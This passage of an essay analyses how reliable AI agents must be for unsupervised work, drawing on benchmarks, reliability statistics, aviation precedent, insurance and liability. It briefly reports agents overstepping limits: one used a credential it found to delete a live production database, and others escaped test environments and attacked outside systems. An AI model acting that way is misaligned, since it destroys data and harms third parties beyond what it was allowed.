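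The long-tail model gives the same law, with $\alpha = 1 - 1/a$. Engineers usually quote growth exponents between 0.3 and 0.6, which correspond to $a$ between 1.4 and 2.5. Each additional nine takes about 2,200 times as much running at an exponent of 0.3 and 46 times as much at 0.6. If total runs double every year, a nine would take between 5.5 and 11 years. These exponents come from hardware that engineers were deliberately testing and repairing, so $a = 2$ is a plausible but slightly optimistic guess for agents.

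Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield found a more encouraging result for software in 1996. Suppose a program starts with $N$ faults, and programmers remove each one perfectly the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at rate $\lambda$ survives $t$ hours of use with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, so it adds $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$ to the expected failure rate. That amount is largest when $\lambda = 1/t$, which gives a limit that holds whatever the individual rates are:

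$$\text{failure rate} \le \frac{N}{e\,t}$$

Under this limit, ten times more use is enough to guarantee another nine of reliability, which takes 3.3 years if total use doubles yearly. But the guarantee holds only if the number of faults is finite and known. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2018 that this may not be true of driving. If the distribution of surprises on the road has a heavy enough tail, there will always be more rare ones, and fixing those that have already happened will barely lower the rate at which new ones appear.

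Reliability growth models fit agents even less well. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical reliability engineering needs a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands and a fixed set of operating conditions. An agent may get the right result by an unsafe route, receive requests that no designer listed, and work with software that changes every month. When the underlying model is replaced, the new one may also fail where the old one had stopped failing. The growth curves are therefore better for estimating how much effort each additional nine of reliability (such as going from 99% to 99.9%) could take than for predicting when agents will reach it.

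### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Rabanser and his colleagues at Princeton tried to measure progress directly. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released from early 2024 to mid-2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the newest. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers kept only the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors.

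They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions five ways, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. They also asked each agent how confident it was after it finished. From the results they calculated twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Across repeated runs: the outcome, the mix of actions, the order of actions, and the cost |
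| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety separate because an average would hide rare but very serious violations.

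Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives final scores of 16.7% to 80.0% for accuracy and 0.69 to 0.87 for overall reliability, where 1 is perfect. Agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but rewording an instruction without changing its meaning noticeably affected some of them.

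The results on confidence are the most relevant to unsupervised work. Newer models are better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but not reliably better at telling which tasks they got wrong. One metric measures the probability that an agent was more confident about a random success than about a random failure, so random guessing would score 0.5. The agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate one scored 0.54. A firm that used that agent's confidence to decide which results to check would do hardly better than picking at random.

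The headline comparison is weaker evidence about nines of reliability than it looks. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores only 0.64, though most firms would much prefer it to one that always fails. In the tracker's figures, the agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for consistency of outcome, and one with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.55. An agent can therefore go from useless to fairly good without raising this score.

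That was partly intentional. In *New Paper*, a post about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that they designed the metrics so that better accuracy would not automatically raise them. They chose the metrics before running the experiments, which gives some protection against bias. The first version mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a consistency score of zero, so its consistency range of 30 to 75% was too low. The corrected range, which also reflects newer models and repaired tests, is 55 to 87%.

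In the same post, they calculate that agents would become perfectly reliable in three years if reliability kept rising in a straight line. They reject this projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for high-stakes work. The study doesn't test whether each cut is equally hard, since 26 customer-service tasks are far too few to distinguish 99% reliability from 99.9%. It does provide good evidence that agents' knowledge of their own mistakes is improving slowly.

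*AI's Reliability Gap* extends the argument to other benchmarks. Scores on simulated banking support and on factual accuracy have risen more slowly than a general index of AI capability. But these are single-try scores, so they are evidence that agents are improving more slowly at realistic work than at exam questions, not that their consistency is lagging.

The essay's repeated-run figures are more informative. GPT-5.5 got about 37% of the banking tasks right on a single try and about 21% right four times in a row. If it had a 37% chance on every task, it would have got only 2% right four times in a row, so it must do some of the tasks very reliably. GPT-5.5 Pro got about 78% of a set of tax tasks right on a single try and 29% right five times in a row, as expected if every attempt had an independent 78% chance of success. Taken at face value, the tax failures are more dangerous for a firm,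 because an agent could pass a test on a task and fail the same task a week later.

### Simple questions, asked many times

Newer models have done better on a benchmark that measures repeated success. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers asked every question six times, then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

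The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on all 16 tries, they averaged 85.8%. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

Almost all failures of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were repeatable. It was wrong on 2.2% of single tries, and it would fail four out of four tries on 2.1% of questions. Developers can find and fix a failure that happens every time much more easily than one that happens only sometimes.

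When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a family, it usually failed only one of the four and got the other three right on all six tries. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The "types" in the long-tail model may therefore be much narrower than they look to a person, so passing three versions of a task is weak evidence about the fourth. Because different models share failures, having a second vendor's model check the first is also less of a safeguard than it seems.

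The benchmark gives a rough idea of how fast the newest models are improving. On the 16-try measure, GPT-6 Astra failed 16.6% of families and GPT-6.2 Astra failed 7.6%. The failure rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable fell from 50.3% in version 5.1 to 26.3% in version 5.2. All four models came out after the researchers finished writing the questions in late July, so these gains took less than four months. At that pace, adding a nine of reliability (cutting the failure rate tenfold) would take about a year.

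That estimate is uncertain. The margins of error are 4 to 8 percentage points, and GPT-6.2 Astra improved single-try success only from 96.8% to 97.8%. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for everyday requests. Still, the benchmark measures repeated success, which has recently improved fast and is closer to what a firm needs than consistency in Rabanser's sense.

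### Do agents have to learn on the job?

All of this leaves open how the failures go away. In the long-tail model, an agent gets better only by running into trouble, but the new versions of GPT and Claude improved on questions they had probably never seen. Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan disagreed about which kind of learning matters more in an April 2025 conversation, published as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

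Narayanan thought that agents could learn to handle unusual cases, but that much of the learning would have to happen on the job in real organisations. This slows progress because developers have to wait for the data and few customers want to be test subjects, especially where mistakes are expensive. He expected research assistants to succeed before shopping agents because a poor report does less harm than a wrong purchase.

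Cotra thought agents might lack only one or two general abilities, such as noticing their own errors and learning from a few examples. Once those reached a human level, developers might not have to "grind out" reliability with huge amounts of data. She suggested that 10 million practice runs on video games might reduce the number of real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from 10 million to 10,000.

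In the long-tail model with $a = 2$, a thousandfold saving like that would add one and a half nines of reliability. Agents would reach a given level of reliability ten years sooner if the number of runs doubles yearly, or a little over three years sooner if it doubles every four months. Each further nine would take as long as before, unless the agents' general abilities also kept improving.

The model can include that too. Suppose that an agent fails on only a share $q$ of the types it has never met, and that better training halves $q$ every $H$ years. The time per nine becomes:

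$$T = \frac{\log_2 10}{\dfrac{1-1/a}{D} + \dfrac{1}{H}}$$

With $a = 2$ and runs doubling yearly, adding a nine of reliability takes 6.6 years if $q$ never changes, 3.3 years if $q$ halves every two years, and 2.2 years if $q$ halves every year. Cotra's view amounts to a small $H$, while Narayanan's amounts to a large $H$ for work that depends on knowing an organisation.

Narayanan was clear about what would change his mind:

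- strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations
- a real-world skill developed mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client
- an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell
- a general personal assistant that worked well without special preparation in 2025 or 2026
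- evidence from inside AI companies that staff were letting agents make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money

Cotra was less specific. She wanted to know how well training on games, simulations and internal use carries over to messier work, but she had found no good way to measure it. Presumably she would move towards Narayanan's view if every new job kept needing a lot of its own data.

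Narayanan said in 2025 that he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing alone could solve reliability. Kelly and colleagues' results now count against that view for text, but much less for images. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its failures on families of mathematical and rule-following questions fell more than tenfold, from 44.9% to 2.5%, with no new data from the field. On questions about images, they fell only from 33.2% to 30.1%. Visual mistakes made up about 73% of all wrong answers in the benchmark, so agents that work by looking at a screen may gain less from extra reasoning than agents that work with text.

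Internal use is closer to the test that both of them proposed, and the evidence from it is also mixed. METR visited Anthropic and found that AI was substantially speeding up research there, which fits Cotra's expectation that companies would apply agents to their own work first. But in the figures Naam collected, OpenAI's agents did far worse on real internal jobs than benchmarks implied. OpenAI's staff know the agents well and can watch them fail every day, so if reliability transferred easily from training, this gap should be smaller there than almost anywhere else. However, some of those jobs may have been impossible as written.

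One benchmark in *AI's Reliability Gap* removes information that an agent needs and tests whether the agent notices and asks for it. Given three tries, models completed about 75 to 89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24% when some was missing. GPT-5.5 later completed about 29% with information missing. Missing information is normal in office work, which may explain why real jobs are harder and supports Narayanan's argument. But the benchmark reproduced the problem with a simulated colleague, and developers can train agents in the same way without waiting for customers.

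Running a simulation more times doesn't add the situations it leaves out. Suppose a simulated finance department includes the situations that make up 99% of real cases. If nothing an agent learns there transfers to the other 1%, it will keep failing in 1% of real cases however many runs it does. Raising its reliability above 99% then requires real use or a more general ability to cope with unfamiliar situations.

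Forecasters should therefore use different rates for different jobs. In software, an agent can practise in an exact copy of the system it will work on, and automated tests reveal many of its mistakes within minutes, so one to two years per nine is plausible. In disputes with suppliers, the other side's behaviour is hard to simulate and a bad settlement may take months to discover, so a rate closer to the table's 6.6 years is safer, at least until agents get better at recognising when they can't handle a task.

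## How much reliability a task needs and how it can be shown

If each extra nine of reliability takes one to seven years, a forecast depends heavily on how many nines a task needs. That number depends mostly on how much a failure costs compared with a check. The firm, and sometimes its insurer or a regulator, also needs evidence that the agent is that reliable, and for some tasks no practical amount of testing can provide it.

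### When it pays to stop checking

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability $p$. A check costs $C$ and catches every failure, and an unchecked failure costs $L$. Checking every result costs $C$ per task, while checking none costs $(1-p)L$ on average. Leaving the task unchecked becomes cheaper once the success rate passes the break-even reliability:

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{C}{L}$$

If a check costs $50, a task whose failures cost $500 needs a success rate of 90% to go unchecked, and one whose failures cost $50,000 needs 99.9%. The same agent could therefore be reliable enough to reconcile petty cash without checks but far from reliable enough to pay large suppliers that way.

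Cheaper checks raise the reliability an agent needs before it makes sense to stop checking its work. If better review tools cut the cost of a check to $5, a task where failure costs $500 needs 99% reliability instead of 90%, because checking is worthwhile until the failure rate falls to 1%. Tools that help people review agents' work could therefore delay unsupervised work. An automated test that needs no person has the opposite effect, because it makes the whole system more reliable.

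The formula assumes that checks catch every failure, but people miss some. If a check catches only a share $d$ of failures, it is worth less, and the break-even reliability falls to $1 - C/(dL)$.

With a reviewer who catches half of the $50,000 failures, the break-even is 99.8%. An agent that reliable may still be a poor choice, because failures and any checks add an average of $100 a task to its price. If an employee could do the task reliably for $80 more than the agent, the firm should use the employee. Eisele (2026), in *Trusting an Agent Beyond Your Expertise*, argues that the decision to trust an agent depends on how much the person in charge knows about the task, how far a mistake could spread, whether anyone can recover from it, and who else relies on the system.

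The loss in the formula is an average, and rare disasters can dominate it. Suppose 99 out of 100 failures cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million. The average loss is about $10,100, so the break-even success rate is 99.5%, but a manager who had seen only typical failures would estimate it at 50%. If the agent succeeds 99% of the time, that manager has a 90% chance of seeing no disaster in the first 1,000 tasks. Capping the loss from any failure at $5,000 would lower the average to about $150 and the break-even rate to 66%.

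Undoing failures helps in a similar way. If staff can reverse nine in ten of the $50,000 failures for $200 each, the task needs 99% reliability instead of 99.9%. But staff have to notice the failures in time, and the agent has to stay where its mistakes are reversible. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent working in a test copy of the systems of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials, found a key to the company's cloud storage in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the volume that held the live database.

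Copies of one agent can also fail together. Suppose 10,000 firms each give an agent one $50,000 task a day, and it succeeds 99.9% of the time. If failures are independent, about ten firms a day lose $50,000 each, and an insurer can cover that from premiums. If every failure has the same cause, the firms lose nothing for years and then $500 million in one day. The average loss is the same, but a loss that large may bankrupt the insurer. A single firm that runs thousands of tasks a day faces the same risk, as Knight Capital did.

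### How many clean runs it takes

If an agent's true failure rate is $f$, its chance of getting through $n$ independent runs without failing is $(1-f)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $f$, a firm needs enough clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a single failure.

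| Cost of an unchecked failure | Break-even reliability, if a check costs $50 | Failure-free runs needed | Cost of checking those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 90% | 29 | About $1,500 |
| $5,000 | 99% | 299 | About $15,000 |
| $50,000 | 99.9% | 2,995 | About $150,000 |
| $5 million | 99.999% | About 300,000 | About $15 million |

The checking always costs about three times as much as one failure, because the number of runs needed rises in proportion as each check gets cheaper. A firm can afford this for most office tasks, especially as it would be checking the work anyway during the wait. The wait can still be long, since a firm with 250 such tasks a month needs a year to reach 3,000.

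An agent that only just meets the standard is very likely to fail the test. With a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance. If the firm allows one failure, it needs about 4,750 runs, and the better agent would pass 92% of the time. In practice, an agent may need a failure rate nearly ten times lower than the task requires before the firm can use its record to show that it is good enough.

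A clean record is also weaker evidence about the long run than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that someone who starts with no other information, and then sees a program run for a time $t_0$ without failing, should put the chance that it lasts a further time $t$ at:

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A run of tasks without a failure has about an even chance of being followed by another of the same length. After 3,000 clean invoices, for example, the next invoice is very likely to be fine, but there is about a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next 3,000.

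### Driving and critical software

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applied the same arithmetic to cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20% safer than people, demonstrating that would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common than deaths, so demonstrating a 20% improvement in injuries would take only 161 million miles.

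Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before the public used them, and recommended pilot schemes and rules that adapt as evidence comes in. That is roughly what happened, since Waymo opened its driverless service to the public long before its cars had driven 275 million miles.

Reliability is harder still to show for software that people's lives depend on. A common target for aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an engineer with no other grounds for confidence would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds of a billion more. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Engineers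 testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a military-style command and control system, in which nearly 12 times as much testing raised the average time between failures by a factor of only 3.7. This is close to what the long-tail model predicts with an exponent of 2, so 2 may be a reasonable guess for some software.

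Regulators responded by accepting other kinds of evidence or by requiring less reliability from the software. The aviation guidelines of the time set no numerical target for software errors, because nobody could verify one, and relied on good engineering practice instead. Under guidelines for British nuclear plants, engineers were never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs to be safer than that needs a separate safeguard. A firm that caps an agent's payments takes the same approach, getting the remaining reliability it needs from a safeguard simple enough to test.

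The safeguard has to fail independently of the agent. Butler and Finelli describe three programs, written by separate teams, that vote once a second. If each is wrong once in a million votes and their errors are independent, the chance that the system fails in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, the chance could be as high as one in 100. Experiments had already found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. AI models do too, so a fixed limit in ordinary code is a better safeguard than a second model.

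### Why copies shorten the wait and updates lengthen it

Running more copies of a system produces evidence of its reliability faster. Kalra (2016) points out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could cover RAND's 275 million miles in six weeks. Agents are much cheaper to copy than cars, and a vendor could run 3,000 tasks in an afternoon. Finding out which tasks failed is harder, especially where no automated test can check the results.

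Vendors also replace their models often, and each new model's reliability has to be measured afresh. Suppose a firm checks 500 tasks a month and its vendor changes the model every four months. Even if every checked task succeeds, the firm has only 2,000 runs per version, which is enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 670 but not below 1 in 1,000. The firm can refuse updates to build a longer record, but it would then miss out on a better agent.

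The vendor's history provides some evidence of reliability. Another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas gives the chance of success next time as $(n+1)/(n+2)$ if a developer has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$ and nothing else is known. Eight good versions in a row therefore justify 90% confidence in the ninth, which is a lot for a spam filter but very little for a payment system.

A track record is also weaker evidence when the work changes. A program's reliability depends on where people use it, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a record from one setting to another. A thousand domestic invoices processed without error are poor evidence that an agent will handle foreign ones correctly. Similarly, 3,000 runs are not worth much if they consist of 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, since agents tend to pass or fail the same task every time.

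If reviewers notice only half of the failures, 3,000 apparently clean runs show a failure rate below 1 in 500. Evidence also accumulates more slowly once the firm stops checking every task. If it checks one task in fifty, the agent must complete 150,000 tasks to yield 3,000 checks, and it may have changed several times by then.

### How twin-engine airliners got permission to cross oceans

Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem by extending permission in steps. If one engine of a two-engine airliner fails, the plane has to reach an airport on the other. American rules therefore kept these planes within 60 minutes of an airport, flying on one engine. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), a rule by the US aviation regulator, recounts how the limit grew as engines improved. The first exceptions, in 1977, allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean. Another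 in 2000 allowed 207 minutes on some North Pacific flights. The main steps now have these thresholds, set out in FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*:

| Maximum time from an airport | First generally available | Engine shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 |
| More than 180 minutes | 2007 | 0.01 |

Under the standard route, planes around the world with the same combination of airframe and engine must first accumulate 250,000 engine-hours between them. At the threshold rate for 120-minute approval, that would include about 12 shutdowns, enough to estimate the rate reasonably well. The airline also needed approval. Before 2007 it normally had to operate the plane for a year before flying 120 minutes from an airport, and then fly at that limit for another year before moving to 180. The FAA kept monitoring shutdowns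 and could withdraw its approval if the rate rose.

The regulator could calculate the risk of losing both engines from the shutdown rate of single engines, without measuring it directly. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance of losing one engine on an eight-hour flight and the other during a three-hour diversion is about one in 50 million, if the engines fail independently. By the rule of three, demonstrating that directly would take about 150 million flights without a double failure. The rules also restrict identical maintenance on both engines because it could introduce the same mistake into each.

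A firm could copy this by raising an agent's payment limit tenfold each time its record supports a tenfold lower error rate. Small payments would provide evidence while mistakes still cost little, although large invoices may go wrong in different ways. The main difference is that an engine design stays in service for decades, whereas an agent may soon be replaced by a new version. Aviation has partly addressed this problem too. For the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced a route to approval based on tests and on proof that the new plane had none of its predecessors' known flaws. A combined route requires most of those tests and only 15,000 engine-hours of service. A firm could likewise count part of an old agent's record toward a new version if the new version passed every case the old one had failed.

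It took 11 years to get from 75 minutes to 180. Agents can accumulate runs much faster than engines accumulate hours, but a customer that insists on a year of experience at each step would still need several years to reach the last one.

### Insurers and courts in 2026

Most office work needs no permit, so a firm can usually decide alone whether an agent is reliable enough to use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators to keep modern AI out of safety-critical decisions for a long time. Between these extremes, whether an agent is used depends heavily on who pays when something goes wrong.

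Many existing policies may cover agents without insurers having intended it. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' wording doesn't mention AI, which leaves claims open to dispute. Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. In July, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that more of them were asking state regulators for permission to use three standard clauses, which exclude injury, property damage, or reputational and similar harms arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley has a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability. Nobody yet knew how many insurers would adopt the standard clauses, and no leading court case had tested them. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general and professional policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

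Insurers have little experience to base prices on. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, opposes broad AI exclusions and says there have been very few claims. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes him as wanting to "better understand how these risks aggregate", which is the problem of copies of the same agent failing together.

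At least one company plans to sell insurance against failures by AI agents. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy for smaller American firms that use agents, available from 1 January 2027. It covers incidents in which an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces inaccurate output. The cover can include money that the firm can't recover and the usage charges of an agent stuck in a loop. This is good evidence that the company thinks the risk is insurable, but the announcement gives no prices or limits, and a low limit would leave most of a large loss with the firm.

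The law is less settled on who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems without instructions. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) finds no clear legal answer. Negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care, and in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne, a lawyer, questions whether that standard is adequate if reasonable care can't remove the risk.

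So far, "the agent did it" looks likely to be a poor defence. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat agents as independent actors. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of weak safeguards. Schneier (2026) recounts in *AI and Liability* that in June a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the argument that users can check them. That case concerned published statements, but a vendor who tells customers to check everything may not be able to rely on the warning.

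ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that an EU directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people, even if the company was not at fault. The directive doesn't cover lost money, and JPMorgan makes the client bear any losses its agent causes. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about reviving such rules.

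### Cars or software?

Most office tasks are closer to ordinary software than to driving in how much harm a failure can do. With a payment cap and a way to undo mistakes, many need only one to three nines of reliability (90% to 99.9%), which a firm can demonstrate with 30 to 3,000 checked runs. Driving needs far higher reliability because a crash can kill someone and nobody can cap the damage.

Who bears the loss matters as much as its size. A firm whose agent records the firm's own invoices incorrectly harms only itself. It can set its own break-even reliability, and the new exclusions from general liability policies hardly affect it, because those policies mainly cover claims by other people. If an accountant's agent makes errors in clients' tax returns, the clients bear the first loss and can sue. The accountant's professional policy may exclude the claim, and a court may give little weight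 to the agent's having been right 99.9% of the time. The accountant's position is closer to that of a robotaxi company, even though nobody is physically injured.

The same agent could therefore work alone inside firms for years before professionals let it do the same job for clients. Cowbell's policy could show whether that gap is closing. If its premiums fall and its coverage limits rise after a year or two of claims, outsiders will have evidence about costly failures that doesn't come from a vendor's own tests.

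## How far agents are trusted with unsupervised work in 2026

Because insurers have few claims to learn from so far, the best evidence of how far people trust agents comes from the companies that develop them, which can see how customers and staff use them. In 2026 people still supervise most of what agents do, but they approve fewer individual steps as they gain experience.

### What users let Claude do alone

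Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The rest came from the API that other companies use to build their own agents on Claude, where the researchers could see only single actions, such as running a program or sending a message.

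Claude Code's default settings make the user approve every action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned this off in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work Claude does between a human message and when it stops.) Experienced users seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. Their sessions still don't count as unsupervised, because the user may be following along and may read all the code afterwards.

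The rise in automatic approval may partly reflect who keeps using the product. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day or more. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

The median turn lasts 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and called the gap a "deployment overhang".

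That is good evidence that trust can grow without a better model, but weaker evidence that users are too cautious. METR estimated that the best Claude model of the time had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. All three survival curves discussed earlier imply that the same agent would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person less than five minutes. A user who could tolerate only one failure in a hundred therefore had very little unused capability to draw on.

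Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built. About 80% came from agents with some visible safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where approving every step is less practical. Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later, so the share of actions with no human involvement is probably below 27%.

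Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, but a long task takes many actions. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. They probably cluster in a few kinds of work, such as emailing customers, and a firm can require approval for that work without slowing down everything else.

Agents already seem to do some low-risk work with little human direction, such as checking whether computer systems are working properly, sending meeting reminders and watching an inbox for urgent messages. These jobs are short and repetitive, unlike the day-long tasks that forecasters usually ask about.

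Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. In the stops that Anthropic classified, it offered the user a choice between approaches 35% of the time, requested missing passwords or access 12% of the time, and asked for approval 11% of the time. A firm could eliminate many of the access requests by preparing the agent's environment better, as factories did for robots, but choices between approaches are harder to settle in advance.

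### How often agents finish real work

In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests agents on projects from freelancing platforms, including product design, game development, data analysis and scientific writing. A panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept each result (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.8%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at its high-effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Three other recent models in the same comparison scored between 17.9% and 21.3%.

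OpenAI has measured how agents do on tasks that its own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often they finished without human intervention, grouped by how long the task would take a person. Both sets of results look different if one counts failures instead of successes:

| Work | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate | Fall in failure rate |
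|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, best agent | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 40% |
| OpenAI research tasks, two to four hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | 30% |
| OpenAI research tasks, four to eight hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) | 25% |

None of these drops in failure rate is close to the 90% needed to add a nine of reliability. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, but the best agent still fails on most projects. By the break-even formula, a client should use that agent's results unchecked only if a check costs more than 59% of what a failure costs.

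The agent may now be worth trying, though, if the client checks its work. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, the agent costs $20 and judging its work costs $50. If the client hires the freelancer whenever the agent fails, the average cost with Fable 5.2 is 20 + 50 + 0.587 × 500, or about $364. At the 2025 success rate, it would have been about $558, more than hiring the freelancer directly. At these prices, supervised use saves money once the success rate exceeds 14%, but unsupervised use is still a long way off.

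If METR's curve fits these tasks, and each range is represented by its geometric midpoint, OpenAI's figures imply that the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. It doubled every five months, which is between METR's original pace and its recent one. This estimate relies on only two data points per month, and OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If researchers learned which tasks to hand over, some of the gain came from better task selection, which helps a firm just as much but is weaker evidence that the models improved.

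The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without intervention on an estimated 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs for problems, which is still below one nine of reliability (90%).

"Without intervention" is a weaker condition than "unsupervised", because a researcher could have been watching and found no reason to step in. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those tasks may well be the hardest to check, so the true success rate could be lower.

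### When the result has to meet a staff standard

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether AI models could do its own work. Six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results on the criteria it uses for its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that it could safely automate the task.

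The highest scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean agents are 65% of the way to automation, because the criteria they met may have been the easy ones. On every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

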